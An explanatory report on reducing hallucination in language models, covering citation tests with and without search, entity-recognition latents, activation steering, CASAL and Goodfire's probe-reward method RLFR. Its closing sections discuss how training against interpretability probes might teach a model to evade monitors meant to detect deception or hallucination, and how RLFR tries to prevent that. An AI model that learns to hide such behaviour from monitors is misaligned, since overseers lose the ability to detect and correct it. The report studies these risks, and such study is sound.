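| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning on. Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2's by a little over a quarter. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus on programming, but both differences are small enough to be noise, so they don't show that search made the models worse there.

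The high failure rates without search measure the share of claims that are unsupported, not the share that are false. A model without web access has to produce its citations from memory, and a true claim with a wrong reference counts as a failure. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose specialized topics. The rates would be different in ordinary use, where few people ask for a citation on every fact.

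Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for the research questions. A claim can fail in both ways.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the wrong references from both models but reduced the second problem much less, especially for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains this. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Opus cited more encyclopedia pages. If they are right, GPT-5.2 found better sources and then described papers it had not read. Putting the full text of the papers in the prompt would test this explanation.

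The automatic judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with the human verdict on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge is reliable enough for us to trust a fall from 84% to 30%, but not a difference of two or three points.

The reasoning setting also changed the results. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The setting therefore mattered more on these questions than whether the model could search. A comparison of search with no search is fair only if both use the same reasoning setting.

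On the subjects that required citations, failure rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. The model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, so an invented case becomes another source it can answer from. In programming, failure rates fell in later turns because follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to fixing one function.

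### When an agent does not search

An *agent* is a model that chooses its own steps, including whether to search for information. It may have no search tool, or the developer may limit searches because each one takes time and money. Often it doesn't search because it has no sign that it needs to. Some systems search only when the model gives low probability to words in the sentence it is about to write. This avoids searches on easy questions, but it also skips the search when the model is confident and wrong.

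Suppose an agent gets 100 factual questions. It is confident about 40, answers them from its weights and gets 30 right. It searches for the other 60 and gets 54 right. Of its 16 wrong answers, 10 are to questions it never looked up. A perfect search engine would fix only the other 6. To fix the 10, the agent has to get better at judging when it might be wrong, and the confidence rewards in the last section train that skill.

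Models probably go wrong most often on real but obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real ones that few people have heard of. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. They suggest that an invented title matches nothing in the training text, while an obscure one has left a few traces, enough to prompt a guess. A search would help most with obscure subjects, such as a bookbinder with one entry in a Hull newsletter, because a document about them exists.

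Reasoning before answering may help a model decide whether to answer or abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often on obscure subjects with reasoning on than with it off. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend, so developers need to measure the effect for each model.

Making the agent search every time would prevent guesses made without searching, but many searches would return on-topic pages that don't contain the answer. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, models abstained less when given passages. An agent that always searches still needs to recognize when it has found nothing useful.

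## Steering a model's activations while it answers

To abstain or search at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign of what it can and cannot recall. Researchers have found one such sign in some activations, which differ between the people, films and places a model can recall facts about and those it can't. This finding motivates much of the work on steering, because changing these activations might turn a guess into an abstention, or even into the right answer.

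### How a model marks an unfamiliar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for a sign of whether the model knows a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between.

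A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because each one takes part in representing many different things. The researchers therefore used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of fixed lists of numbers, each multiplied by some strength. It has a large stock of these lists, called *latents*, and its training penalizes two things:

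loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents in use)

x is the layer's activations, x̂ is their reconstruction, and λ is the penalty for using another latent. Because only a few latents are active at a time, people can often tell what each one represents.

Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by the difference in how often it was active on known and unknown names, measured at the last token of the name. A latent that was active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They scored the four kinds of name separately and chose the latent with the highest minimum score, so a latent that worked only for films would not be chosen. The highest-scoring latents were in the middle layers.

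The chosen unknown-name latent was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-name latent was active on the real names. The pattern also held for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

They then changed the latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every question. Removing that latent's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals, while raising the known-name latent reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

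Ferrando and colleagues asked the unmodified model for the birth date of a made-up player called Wilson Brown, and it replied that it had no access to such personal details. When they raised the known-name latent, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. Without steering, the model correctly gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but it refused to answer when they raised the unknown-name latent.

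The near-100% refusal rate is weak evidence that steering could reduce hallucination in practice. Every test question concerned a name the model had failed on, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well. The LeBron James example shows that the same change can cause over-refusal, and the experiment did not measure how many correct answers it would turn into refusals.

One reason to expect such losses is that raising the unknown-name latent interferes with recall as well as making refusal more likely. Components called *attention heads* move information from one token to another, and some of them fetch facts about a name from its last token. Raising the latent made these heads take less information from the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

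Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model, and the same latents controlled refusals in the chat model. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses a mechanism built during pretraining. This may partly explain why training on "I don't know" examples can carry over to names outside the training set.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact that a user wants. For this second problem, the researchers looked in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, for latents that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one ranked a right answer and a wrong one in the correct order about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it was most active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

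### Refusal as the default in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke the model's computation down into 30 million *features*, which are similar to latents, and traced how these features affect one another.

In a chat, features for "can't answer" are active by default. When the model recognizes the subject of a question, features for a known answer suppress them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Michael Batkin is an unknown name, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologizes that it can't find him. Outside the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

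The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Raise "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Raise "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
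| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" | Eventually refuses |

The Karpathy question is the most useful of these cases because the model made the original mistake without any steering. Claude credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal. Anthropic describes this as a misfire in which recognizing a name switches off the model's default refusal, and the model then has to produce something plausible.

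Such misfires could also explain why models in Fan and colleagues' tests tended to abstain on invented titles but guess about obscure ones. A name that appears a few times in the training text, as Tilda Marrowby's might, could be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model hasn't learned the person's birth year.

The evidence comes from a handful of selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic, understanding even a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort. The study explains how a particular guess can arise, but it doesn't measure how often guesses arise this way.

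### Building a steering vector

Steering with latents requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, while the more common approach needs only pairs of examples. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this second approach, which developers can apply.

1. Collect contrasting examples. Each question comes with a preferred response and an undesired one.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
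3. Subtract the undesired activations from the preferred ones and average the differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector v.
4. Choose the layer, the token positions and the strength λ, using questions that are not in the final test.
5. When a new question arrives, replace the activations h at the chosen layer and positions with h + λv.
6. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the test questions, and run tests of unrelated abilities.

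Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they average (3, 1) for the preferred responses and (1, 2) for the undesired ones, the steering vector is (2, −1). At a strength of 1.5, steering adds (3, −1.5), which turns activations of (0, 4) into (3, 2.5).

The examples in step 1 determine the vector's effect. A vector built from pairs of true and false answers might make answers more accurate, while one built from pairs of abstentions and guesses makes the model decline to answer more often.

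Researchers differ widely in how they do step 4. Ferrando and colleagues steered only at the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's instruction, with a change about twice as large as the activations. Weng and colleagues steered at every token in one layer, the twelfth in Llama-3-8B, and multiplied the vector by 1.5 to 3.5. These strengths can't be compared between studies because the vectors differ in length.

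### Two early methods on TruthfulQA

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, identified a direction associated with factually correct statements and shifted activations along it while the model answered. They did this only in the attention heads whose activations were most closely related to truthfulness. According to Huang, this raised LLaMA-7B's combined TruthfulQA score by about 12 points but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

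Steering raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.25. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the steered model gave the actual next word about 22% less probability on average. This affects everything the model writes, while the gain was measured on one kind of question.

*DoLa*, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), changes how a model's activations are turned into words, without changing the activations themselves. It predicts the next token once from the final layer and once from an earlier layer, then favors tokens that became more probable in between. The idea is that factual knowledge tends to show up in the later layers, so a year that gains probability late is more likely to be a recalled fact than a common pattern.

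Huang gives DoLa's truthfulness and combined scores for LLaMA-33B, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA | Original | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative, such as "I have no comment" | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

With DoLa, about 53% of the informative answers were true, up from 46%, but the model made more false statements in total because it gave informative answers more often. A developer trying to reduce wrong answers usually wants the model to answer less often. DoLa is still the better choice unless a false answer does almost three times as much harm as a true one does good.

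Weng and colleagues reran both methods on newer models that already had chat training. They used 409 TruthfulQA questions and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was true. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, true answers rose from 45.5% to 47.4% with DoLa and 50.4% with Inference-Time Intervention. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they fell from 48.4% to 47.4% with DoLa and 47.9% with Inference-Time Intervention, a loss of four and two questions. The large gains on the original LLaMA models did not carry over to these two models.

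### Detecting a wrong answer without correcting it

TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, and a model may have stored both the popular error and the truth. Recalling an obscure fact is harder. Roy and colleagues tested steering on 500 questions from TriviaQA, and it corrected no wrong answers in any of their seven models, the smallest of which had 117 million parameters.

One study trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be wrong, and computed the difference in average activations between wrong and right answers. It then added this vector just before the model began its answer, at the layer where the probe worked best, with strengths of up to three standard deviations in both directions. This corrected none of the wrong answers, and neither did intervening at the final layer instead.

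The probes worked moderately well on the larger models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model assigned to its own words did better, at 75%, and requires no extra classifier. This confidence measure beat the probe on every model with at least 410 million parameters.

The probe's advantage is that it can work before the model writes anything. Its accuracy at that point was 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. Software could use this early warning to start a search or withhold an answer, but the signal is weak. Only two of the seven models showed a statistically significant advantage for probing before the answer rather than at a later position, and only one would after a standard correction for multiple tests.

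A probe may succeed where steering fails because a probe only has to detect something that accompanies errors, such as a sign that the subject is obscure. Moving the activations away from that sign could cause the later layers to process the subject as familiar without adding the missing fact. Similarly, the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown when the researchers raised the known-name latent.

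Roy and colleagues counted only corrections, so a vector that turned half of the wrong answers into "I don't know" would also have scored 0%. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that steering could make models abstain. Six of the seven models had no chat training and probably had little tendency to abstain.

A rate of exactly 0% is also surprising because Roy and colleagues repeated the test with random sampling, which usually makes some wrong answers right by luck. They do not report how often steering changed an answer, so the intervention may have been too weak to have any effect or strong enough to ruin the text. Their scoring also required an exact match with the reference after minor clean-up, which can miss a right answer in a longer sentence. The study is good evidence that this simple form of steering does not recover facts, but a replication should report what the steered models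 wrote.

### A different vector for each question

Weng and colleagues' FineSteer method first checks whether to steer, and if so, uses a new vector for each question instead of a fixed one.

The check compares the new question with training questions that called for steering. The method finds the average activations μ of those training questions and the main directions V in which they vary, then computes

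s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

This is the share of the new question's difference from the average that lies along those directions. The method steers when the share is near 1, which means the question resembles the training questions, and mostly leaves the activations alone when the share is low.

The method clusters the differences between preferred and undesired responses and averages each cluster into a vector. To build the steering vector for a question, a small trained component weights these averages and another adds a fine correction. Training took under two minutes on Llama-3-8B.

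| TruthfulQA, answers judged true | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| FineSteer | 62.4% | 54.3% |

This is a gain of about 69 out of 409 questions on Llama and 24 on Qwen. When Weng and colleagues used one fixed vector on Qwen instead of question-specific vectors, the score was 50.9%, so most of the gain there came from adapting the vector to the question.

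These results do not show how many of the new true answers were useful. Weng and colleagues report no informativeness score, and TruthfulQA counts a non-answer as truthful, so some of the gain could come from the model giving more non-answers. They also trained the vector on 408 TruthfulQA questions. A vector trained to steer the model away from popular misconceptions might not reduce errors on obscure facts, such as a bookbinder's birth year.

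The check helps preserve the model's other abilities. Weng and colleagues tested this on a version designed to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 97% to 34% without the check and to 95% with it.

They did not run the equivalent test for the version that reduces hallucination, where the check is harder. Harmful requests and maths problems look very different, but two trivia questions can look alike even if the model can answer only one of them. The check would have to tell those two apart to avoid harming correct answers. Abstention training faces the same problem in finding the boundary of the model's knowledge.

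### Damage to other abilities

Steering harms unrelated abilities because the directions inside a model overlap. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by λ, shifts the activations along any other direction f by λ(f·v), which is zero only when f and v are perpendicular. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple vector addition in Gemma-2-9B reached a 30–40% success rate only with a 10–20% drop in performance on other tasks.

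The broadest test is SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* It tests 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 metrics that include fluency, maths, general knowledge, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Each method had to make the model's responses express a given concept. For comparison, the researchers also asked for the concept in the prompt.

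The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts. The scales run from 0 to 2, and all figures are changes from the original model. A-PSR is a recent method that learns its steering direction through training and adjusts the strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
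| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Difference-of-means steering had a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, but its responses strayed further from what the user had asked. On a wider set of measures, no activation-steering method on either model beat the prompt's effect without causing more damage overall. Stronger steering usually caused more damage. Most methods also harmed relevance and fluency more when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

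None of SteerScope's targets was truthfulness or abstention, so its scores do not predict how large a hallucination vector's side effects would be. They do suggest comparing such a vector with a sentence added to the prompt. Adding one sentence removed most of the made-up facts in the marketplace's extraction test, and adding one made Moon's models abstain on most questions. A steering vector that only makes a model abstain more has to work better than such a sentence, which takes almost no effort to write.

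Steering has one advantage over asking for a confidence level in the prompt, because a developer can vary its strength continuously. Moon's models hardly responded when the prompt asked for 90% confidence instead of 50%. With a steering vector, a developer can try many strengths, count the wrong answers removed and correct answers lost at each, and choose the best trade-off for the product. The chosen strength still applies to every steered question, including those the model would have answered correctly. Developers can avoid intervening on every answer by building the change into the weights or by using a probe's score as a training reward.

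## Training on signals read from inside the model

Two research teams have used a model's activations to train it. Researchers at Meta trained one layer of a model to produce the activations that steering would otherwise produce. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained a model to correct its own claims and used probes to score the corrections.

### How CASAL stores steering in the weights

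Meta's method is CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning). "Amortized" means that the developer does the computation once, during training, rather than for every answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) apply CASAL in five steps.

1. Sort questions into known and unknown from ten sampled answers each, as in abstention fine-tuning, and drop those with four to six right.
2. Record the activations h at one chosen layer, at the last token of the question. The model has not written anything yet, so these activations can only reflect the question.
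3. Subtract the average activations for known questions from the average for unknown ones. The result, v, points towards abstaining, and −v points towards answering.
4. Give each question a target. For an unknown question the target is h + αv, and for a known one it is h − αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Train a copy of that single layer to output the targets, then put its new weights back into the model.

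The loss in step 5 is

loss = average over unknown questions of ‖(h + αv) − h′‖² + average over known questions of ‖(h − αv) − h′‖²

where h′ is what the layer outputs during training. Suppose that, along the steering direction, known questions average 1 and unknown ones average 3, so v is 2. With α = 2, an unknown question at 2.5 gets a target of 6.5, and a known question at 1.2 gets a target of −2.8. The two group averages end up 10 apart, when they started 2 apart. In general, the targets multiply the gap by 1 + 2α.

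Because a new question has no label, the trained layer determines which way to steer the model using only the activations from the layer below. It therefore acts as both a probe and a steering vector. Yang and colleagues compared it with a fixed difference-of-means vector added while the model runs. Hallucination rates on unknown questions were similar with both methods, but the fixed vector made the model worse at known questions.

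CASAL's loss doesn't depend on the text the model writes, so the method relies on later layers to turn the shifted activations into an abstention. The original model already abstained sometimes, since it gave wrong answers to only about half of the unknown TriviaQA questions. The same training might not work on a model that almost never abstains.

### What CASAL gained and what it cost

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, running the last three with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat the others trained on 12,800. All four methods need the same ten-sample labelling, so if each example is one question, CASAL needs about 6,400 sampled answers and the others need 128,000.

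CASAL takes less than a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token. Training layer 16 of a 32-layer model with an ordinary loss means running all 32 layers forwards and 16 backwards, whereas CASAL runs only that layer. It also computes its loss at a single token, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO use every token of the answer.

The table shows how the methods did on questions unlike those in training. For TriviaQA, the training questions were tied to Wikipedia and the test questions to other web pages. For PopQA, the test questions came from a different group than the training questions. For EntityQA, a set of questions about named people and things, the methods were trained on TriviaQA.

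| Method | Unknown, wrongly attempted: TriviaQA | PopQA | EntityQA | Known, refused: TriviaQA | PopQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 74.4% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 15.1% | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 16.3% | 19.2% | 22.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 24.2% | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 19.1% | 13.8% |

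On unknown questions, CASAL led GRPO by about one point on each of the three sets, which is within the reported error margins. Its clearer advantage is that it refused fewer known questions on two of them, TriviaQA and EntityQA. CASAL also needed less data to reduce hallucination about as much as the standard methods did.

The first row for EntityQA may be wrong. Yang and colleagues report the same hallucination rate and accuracy for the original model on EntityQA as on TriviaQA's web questions, to two decimal places. Elsewhere they report its accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.6%, compared with 95.8% here. One row is probably a copying mistake, so the size of the fall on EntityQA is uncertain, but this does not affect the comparison between the trained models.

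The headline reduction of 30–40% appears to be in percentage points, because the paper also describes a fall from 72.4% to 33.3% as a 38.74% reduction. The falls in the table range from 18 to 51 points.

These hallucination rates exclude questions the model knows. In a separate test on known PopQA questions, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.1% after CASAL, compared with 90.3% after DPO. The original model also refused 18.2% of those questions. Since 91.1% and 18.2% add up to more than 100%, accuracy probably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, the model gave wrong answers to about 7% of the known questions before CASAL and 12% after. If a product received about ten known questions for every unknown one, these extra errors would cancel the 51-point gain on unknown questions.

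Performance suffered less on other benchmarks. In the same test, accuracy on known questions fell from 95.8% to 95.3% on TriviaQA and rose from 88.6% to 89.9% on EntityQA. Scores on general knowledge, school maths and graduate-level science changed by less than half a point.

CASAL also reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. On questions about photographs of dishes, the hallucination rate fell by 39 points, but refusals of questions whose answers the model knew rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. On photographs of landmarks, the hallucination rate fell by 45 points with no rise in refusals. Yang and colleagues tested only short questions and leave long answers and reasoning models to future work.

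### How RLFR turns probes into a reward

Chen and colleagues scored long answers during reinforcement learning by having a larger model compare them with saved web pages. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead used probes on the model's own activations. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

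To train the probes, the researchers had Gemma write four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts that call for dense factual detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out every checkable claim and checked each one twice with web search. They kept a verdict only if the two checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% remained undecided. An average answer had 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

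Next, they showed Gemma its unsupported claims one at a time, telling it that a student had written the passage and a grader had flagged the claim. Gemma could stand by the claim, retract it or correct it. It stood by 39% of these false claims. Gemini judged that only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions. One would expect this if Gemma often lacks the fact, because admitting doubt takes less knowledge than supplying the right name or date.

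These labels trained four probes.

| Probe | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Each token of the answer | Whether the token is part of a checkable claim |
| Classification | The whole claim | Whether the claim is unsupported |
| Correction | An attempted correction | Whether it fixes the error without adding another |
| Retraction | An attempted retraction | Whether it withdraws the part that was wrong |

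The first two probes act as a monitor, and the other two supply the reward. In each round of training, the model writes answers and the monitor flags doubtful claims. The model then writes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the attempts, and the reward probes score them from its activations. The same copy also judges, without probes, whether each attempt is readable and specific.

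An unreadable attempt scores −0.2. One that is vague or stands by the claim scores 0. A correction otherwise gets the probe's score s, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction gets

0.65 × (s − λ)

with s − λ kept between the same limits, so it can earn at most about 0.62. This resembles the credit for abstaining in the threshold rule. When λ is 0, a correction pays better than a sure retraction only if its expected score is above 0.62.

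λ keeps the model from relying too heavily on retraction, which is easier to learn than correction. After each step it changes by 0.2 × (r − 0.4), where r is the share of attempts that are retractions, so retracting becomes less rewarding when it makes up more than 40% of attempts. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% of the unsupported claims that the monitor had caught and corrected under 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

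Training rewards only the model's attempts to repair its answers, so any change in how it writes the original answers is a side effect.

After training, the monitor keeps running while the model writes. When the monitor flags a claim, the model adds a remark that often begins "actually, let me check that", then continues its answer. Prasad and colleagues got their best results by sampling 32 candidate remarks for each claim. They selected the action that appeared in most of them, then the candidate that scored highest on the reward probe.

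### Taking the 58% apart

Goodfire's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. The researchers published counts for every configuration, and the averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from.

| Configuration | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction from the original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, no monitor | 15.8 | 10 |
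| Trained Gemma, remarks placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 more |
| The same, after crediting successful remarks | 7.4 | 13 more |

The last row is a calculation. Of the 9.6 unsupported claims left in an answer, the model corrected or retracted 3.1. It also disowned 0.9 true claims, which the researchers count as new errors. That leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors, or 42% of the original number.

A developer who used the trained weights without the probes would get only the first 10 percentage points. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so this improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

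Leaving the remarks in the text accounts for the largest part, 35 points. A remark that a date was wrong can keep the model from building further claims on that date, and it may also make the model more careful. Answers with remarks contained 59.1 claims, about 7% fewer, but the number that Gemini did not mark as unsupported rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of those may be claims within the remarks.

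More than half of the 58% reduction does not require changing any weights. When Prasad and colleagues ran the monitor on the original Gemma and placed its remarks in the text, the overall reduction was about 31%. Training raised it to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 remarks added about one more point. On its product page *Large Language Models*, Goodfire attributes the whole 58% to training with probe rewards and compares it to the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

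The final 13 points depend on counting a false claim as repaired when it stays in the answer with a remark after it. Each answer contains about six such remarks. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare answers from the original and trained models, and it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time. But those answers had no remarks in them, so the test doesn't show whether readers would accept them.

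A correction can also be graded as fixed without supplying the missing fact. In one case, the model invented a 2010 study of cancer cells, then replaced it with a general statement about what many studies have found, and Gemini graded this as fixed. Other corrections replace one error with another. For example, the model withdrew an invented memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, then said he had never published a book, although he has published several.

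### What the monitor misses and what it wrongly flags

With remarks in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were unsupported (precision), and it caught 56% of all the unsupported claims (recall). Of the unsupported claims the monitor caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

When the monitor flagged a true claim, the original Gemma stood by it about 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The reward for standing by a claim was 0 even if the claim was true, so the model learned to back down whenever the monitor flagged one. The loss is limited to 0.9 true claims per answer only because the monitor is fairly precise. With a less precise monitor, or a lower threshold to catch more errors, the model would lose more true claims.

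In about 3% of answers, the remarks disrupted what the model wrote next. One prompt asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model first corrected a detail about the raid, then wrote that it knew of no such case. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had written.

Training did little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks moved by one point or less.

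### Cost, and the comparisons that are missing

The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade the attempts would have cost at least $344,064 for the first 300 steps, at 32,768 attempts per step and $35 per thousand searches. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less, for 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour.

The estimate leaves out the cost of making the two reward probes. Gemini, with search, graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to train them, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price and one search each. With that cost included, the probes are closer to 13 times cheaper than the grader for a single training run. The saving grows if a developer runs training several times on the same model, because the developer pays for the labels only once.

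Choosing remarks with the probes' help also worked better than using Gemma's own ratings. The untrained model wrote 256 remarks for each caught claim. When the probes helped choose the best one, 34% of the claims were corrected or retracted, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own remarks from 1 to 10 and 17% with no selection. Gemma's activations therefore carry information about the quality of a remark that its ratings do not. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained the model with its own ratings as the reward, and it hallucinated more.

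Prasad and colleagues compared RLFR with few alternatives. They did not train a model with the search-using grader as the reward, because of the cost, so nobody knows how much quality is lost by using the cheaper signal. Early in the project they tried supervised fine-tuning on successful corrections, but dropped it when it raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2–4%. They did not compare RLFR with abstention fine-tuning, DPO, confidence rewards, retrieval, or a sentence in the prompt telling Gemma to be careful about facts. The prompt would be a useful control, because untrained remarks alone removed about a quarter of the unsupported claims, perhaps by making the model more cautious.

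Gemini 2.5 Pro made the training labels and also graded the final results, using the same prompts. If it tends to mark obscure true claims as unsupported, the probes and the test would share that bias. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand but do not give an error rate.

### The dispute over training against probes

Suppose a probe detects when a model is making up a date, and training penalizes the model whenever the probe responds. The model could stop making up dates, or it could keep making them up in a way the probe no longer detects, leaving the developer with the original problem and a broken detector. For this reason, some people in AI safety call any training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

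In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out the company's plan to guide training with interpretability. A LessWrong forum user then asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was managing the risk properly.

The critics' main concern is detecting deception in general, not only hallucination. They want to hold interpretability back as a test of whether a model is deceiving people after every other signal has gone into training. Training on it would spoil the test, just as a teacher learns little from an exam whose questions the students have practised. Some also doubt that AI companies would wait for evidence. One critic expects companies to adopt any such method that proves useful unless someone has already shown that it teaches evasion. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in The Information,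 lent this worry some support by reporting that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that experiments should determine whether internal signals are worse proxies than written outputs. Training tends to find the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behavior is to learn. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because a model that repeatedly learns to evade new probes may end up with activations that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

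One commenter pointed out that developers have long done something similar. A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and it is often a language model with a simple, probe-like classifier on its last layer.

### How RLFR tries to prevent evasion

The way a reward enters training matters here. In the kind of reinforcement learning that RLFR uses, the update to the weights follows

average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(response)

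where π(response) is the probability the model gives to its response, R is the reward and b is the average reward in the group. The probe's score is just a number inside R. Training can therefore make a response more or less likely, but it has no signal telling the model how to write the same response with different activations. CASAL is different, since its loss acts on the activations directly. It pushes them towards a clearer distinction between known and unknown questions, so it gives the model no reason to hide that distinction, but it could still disturb other probes that read the same layer.

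Goodfire adds a second barrier by having the reward probes read the frozen copy, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations. Goodfire explains this choice on its web page *Features as Rewards* and describes the general aim as "not fighting gradient descent".

The model could still cheat by writing remarks that score well on the frozen copy's probes but are wrong. The researchers tried to prevent this with simple probes that have few quirks to exploit, checks on readability and specificity, and a KL penalty. The results suggest that this worked. As the probe scores improved, the share of caught claims that Gemini judged corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%, which would not have happened if the model had mainly learned to exploit the probes.

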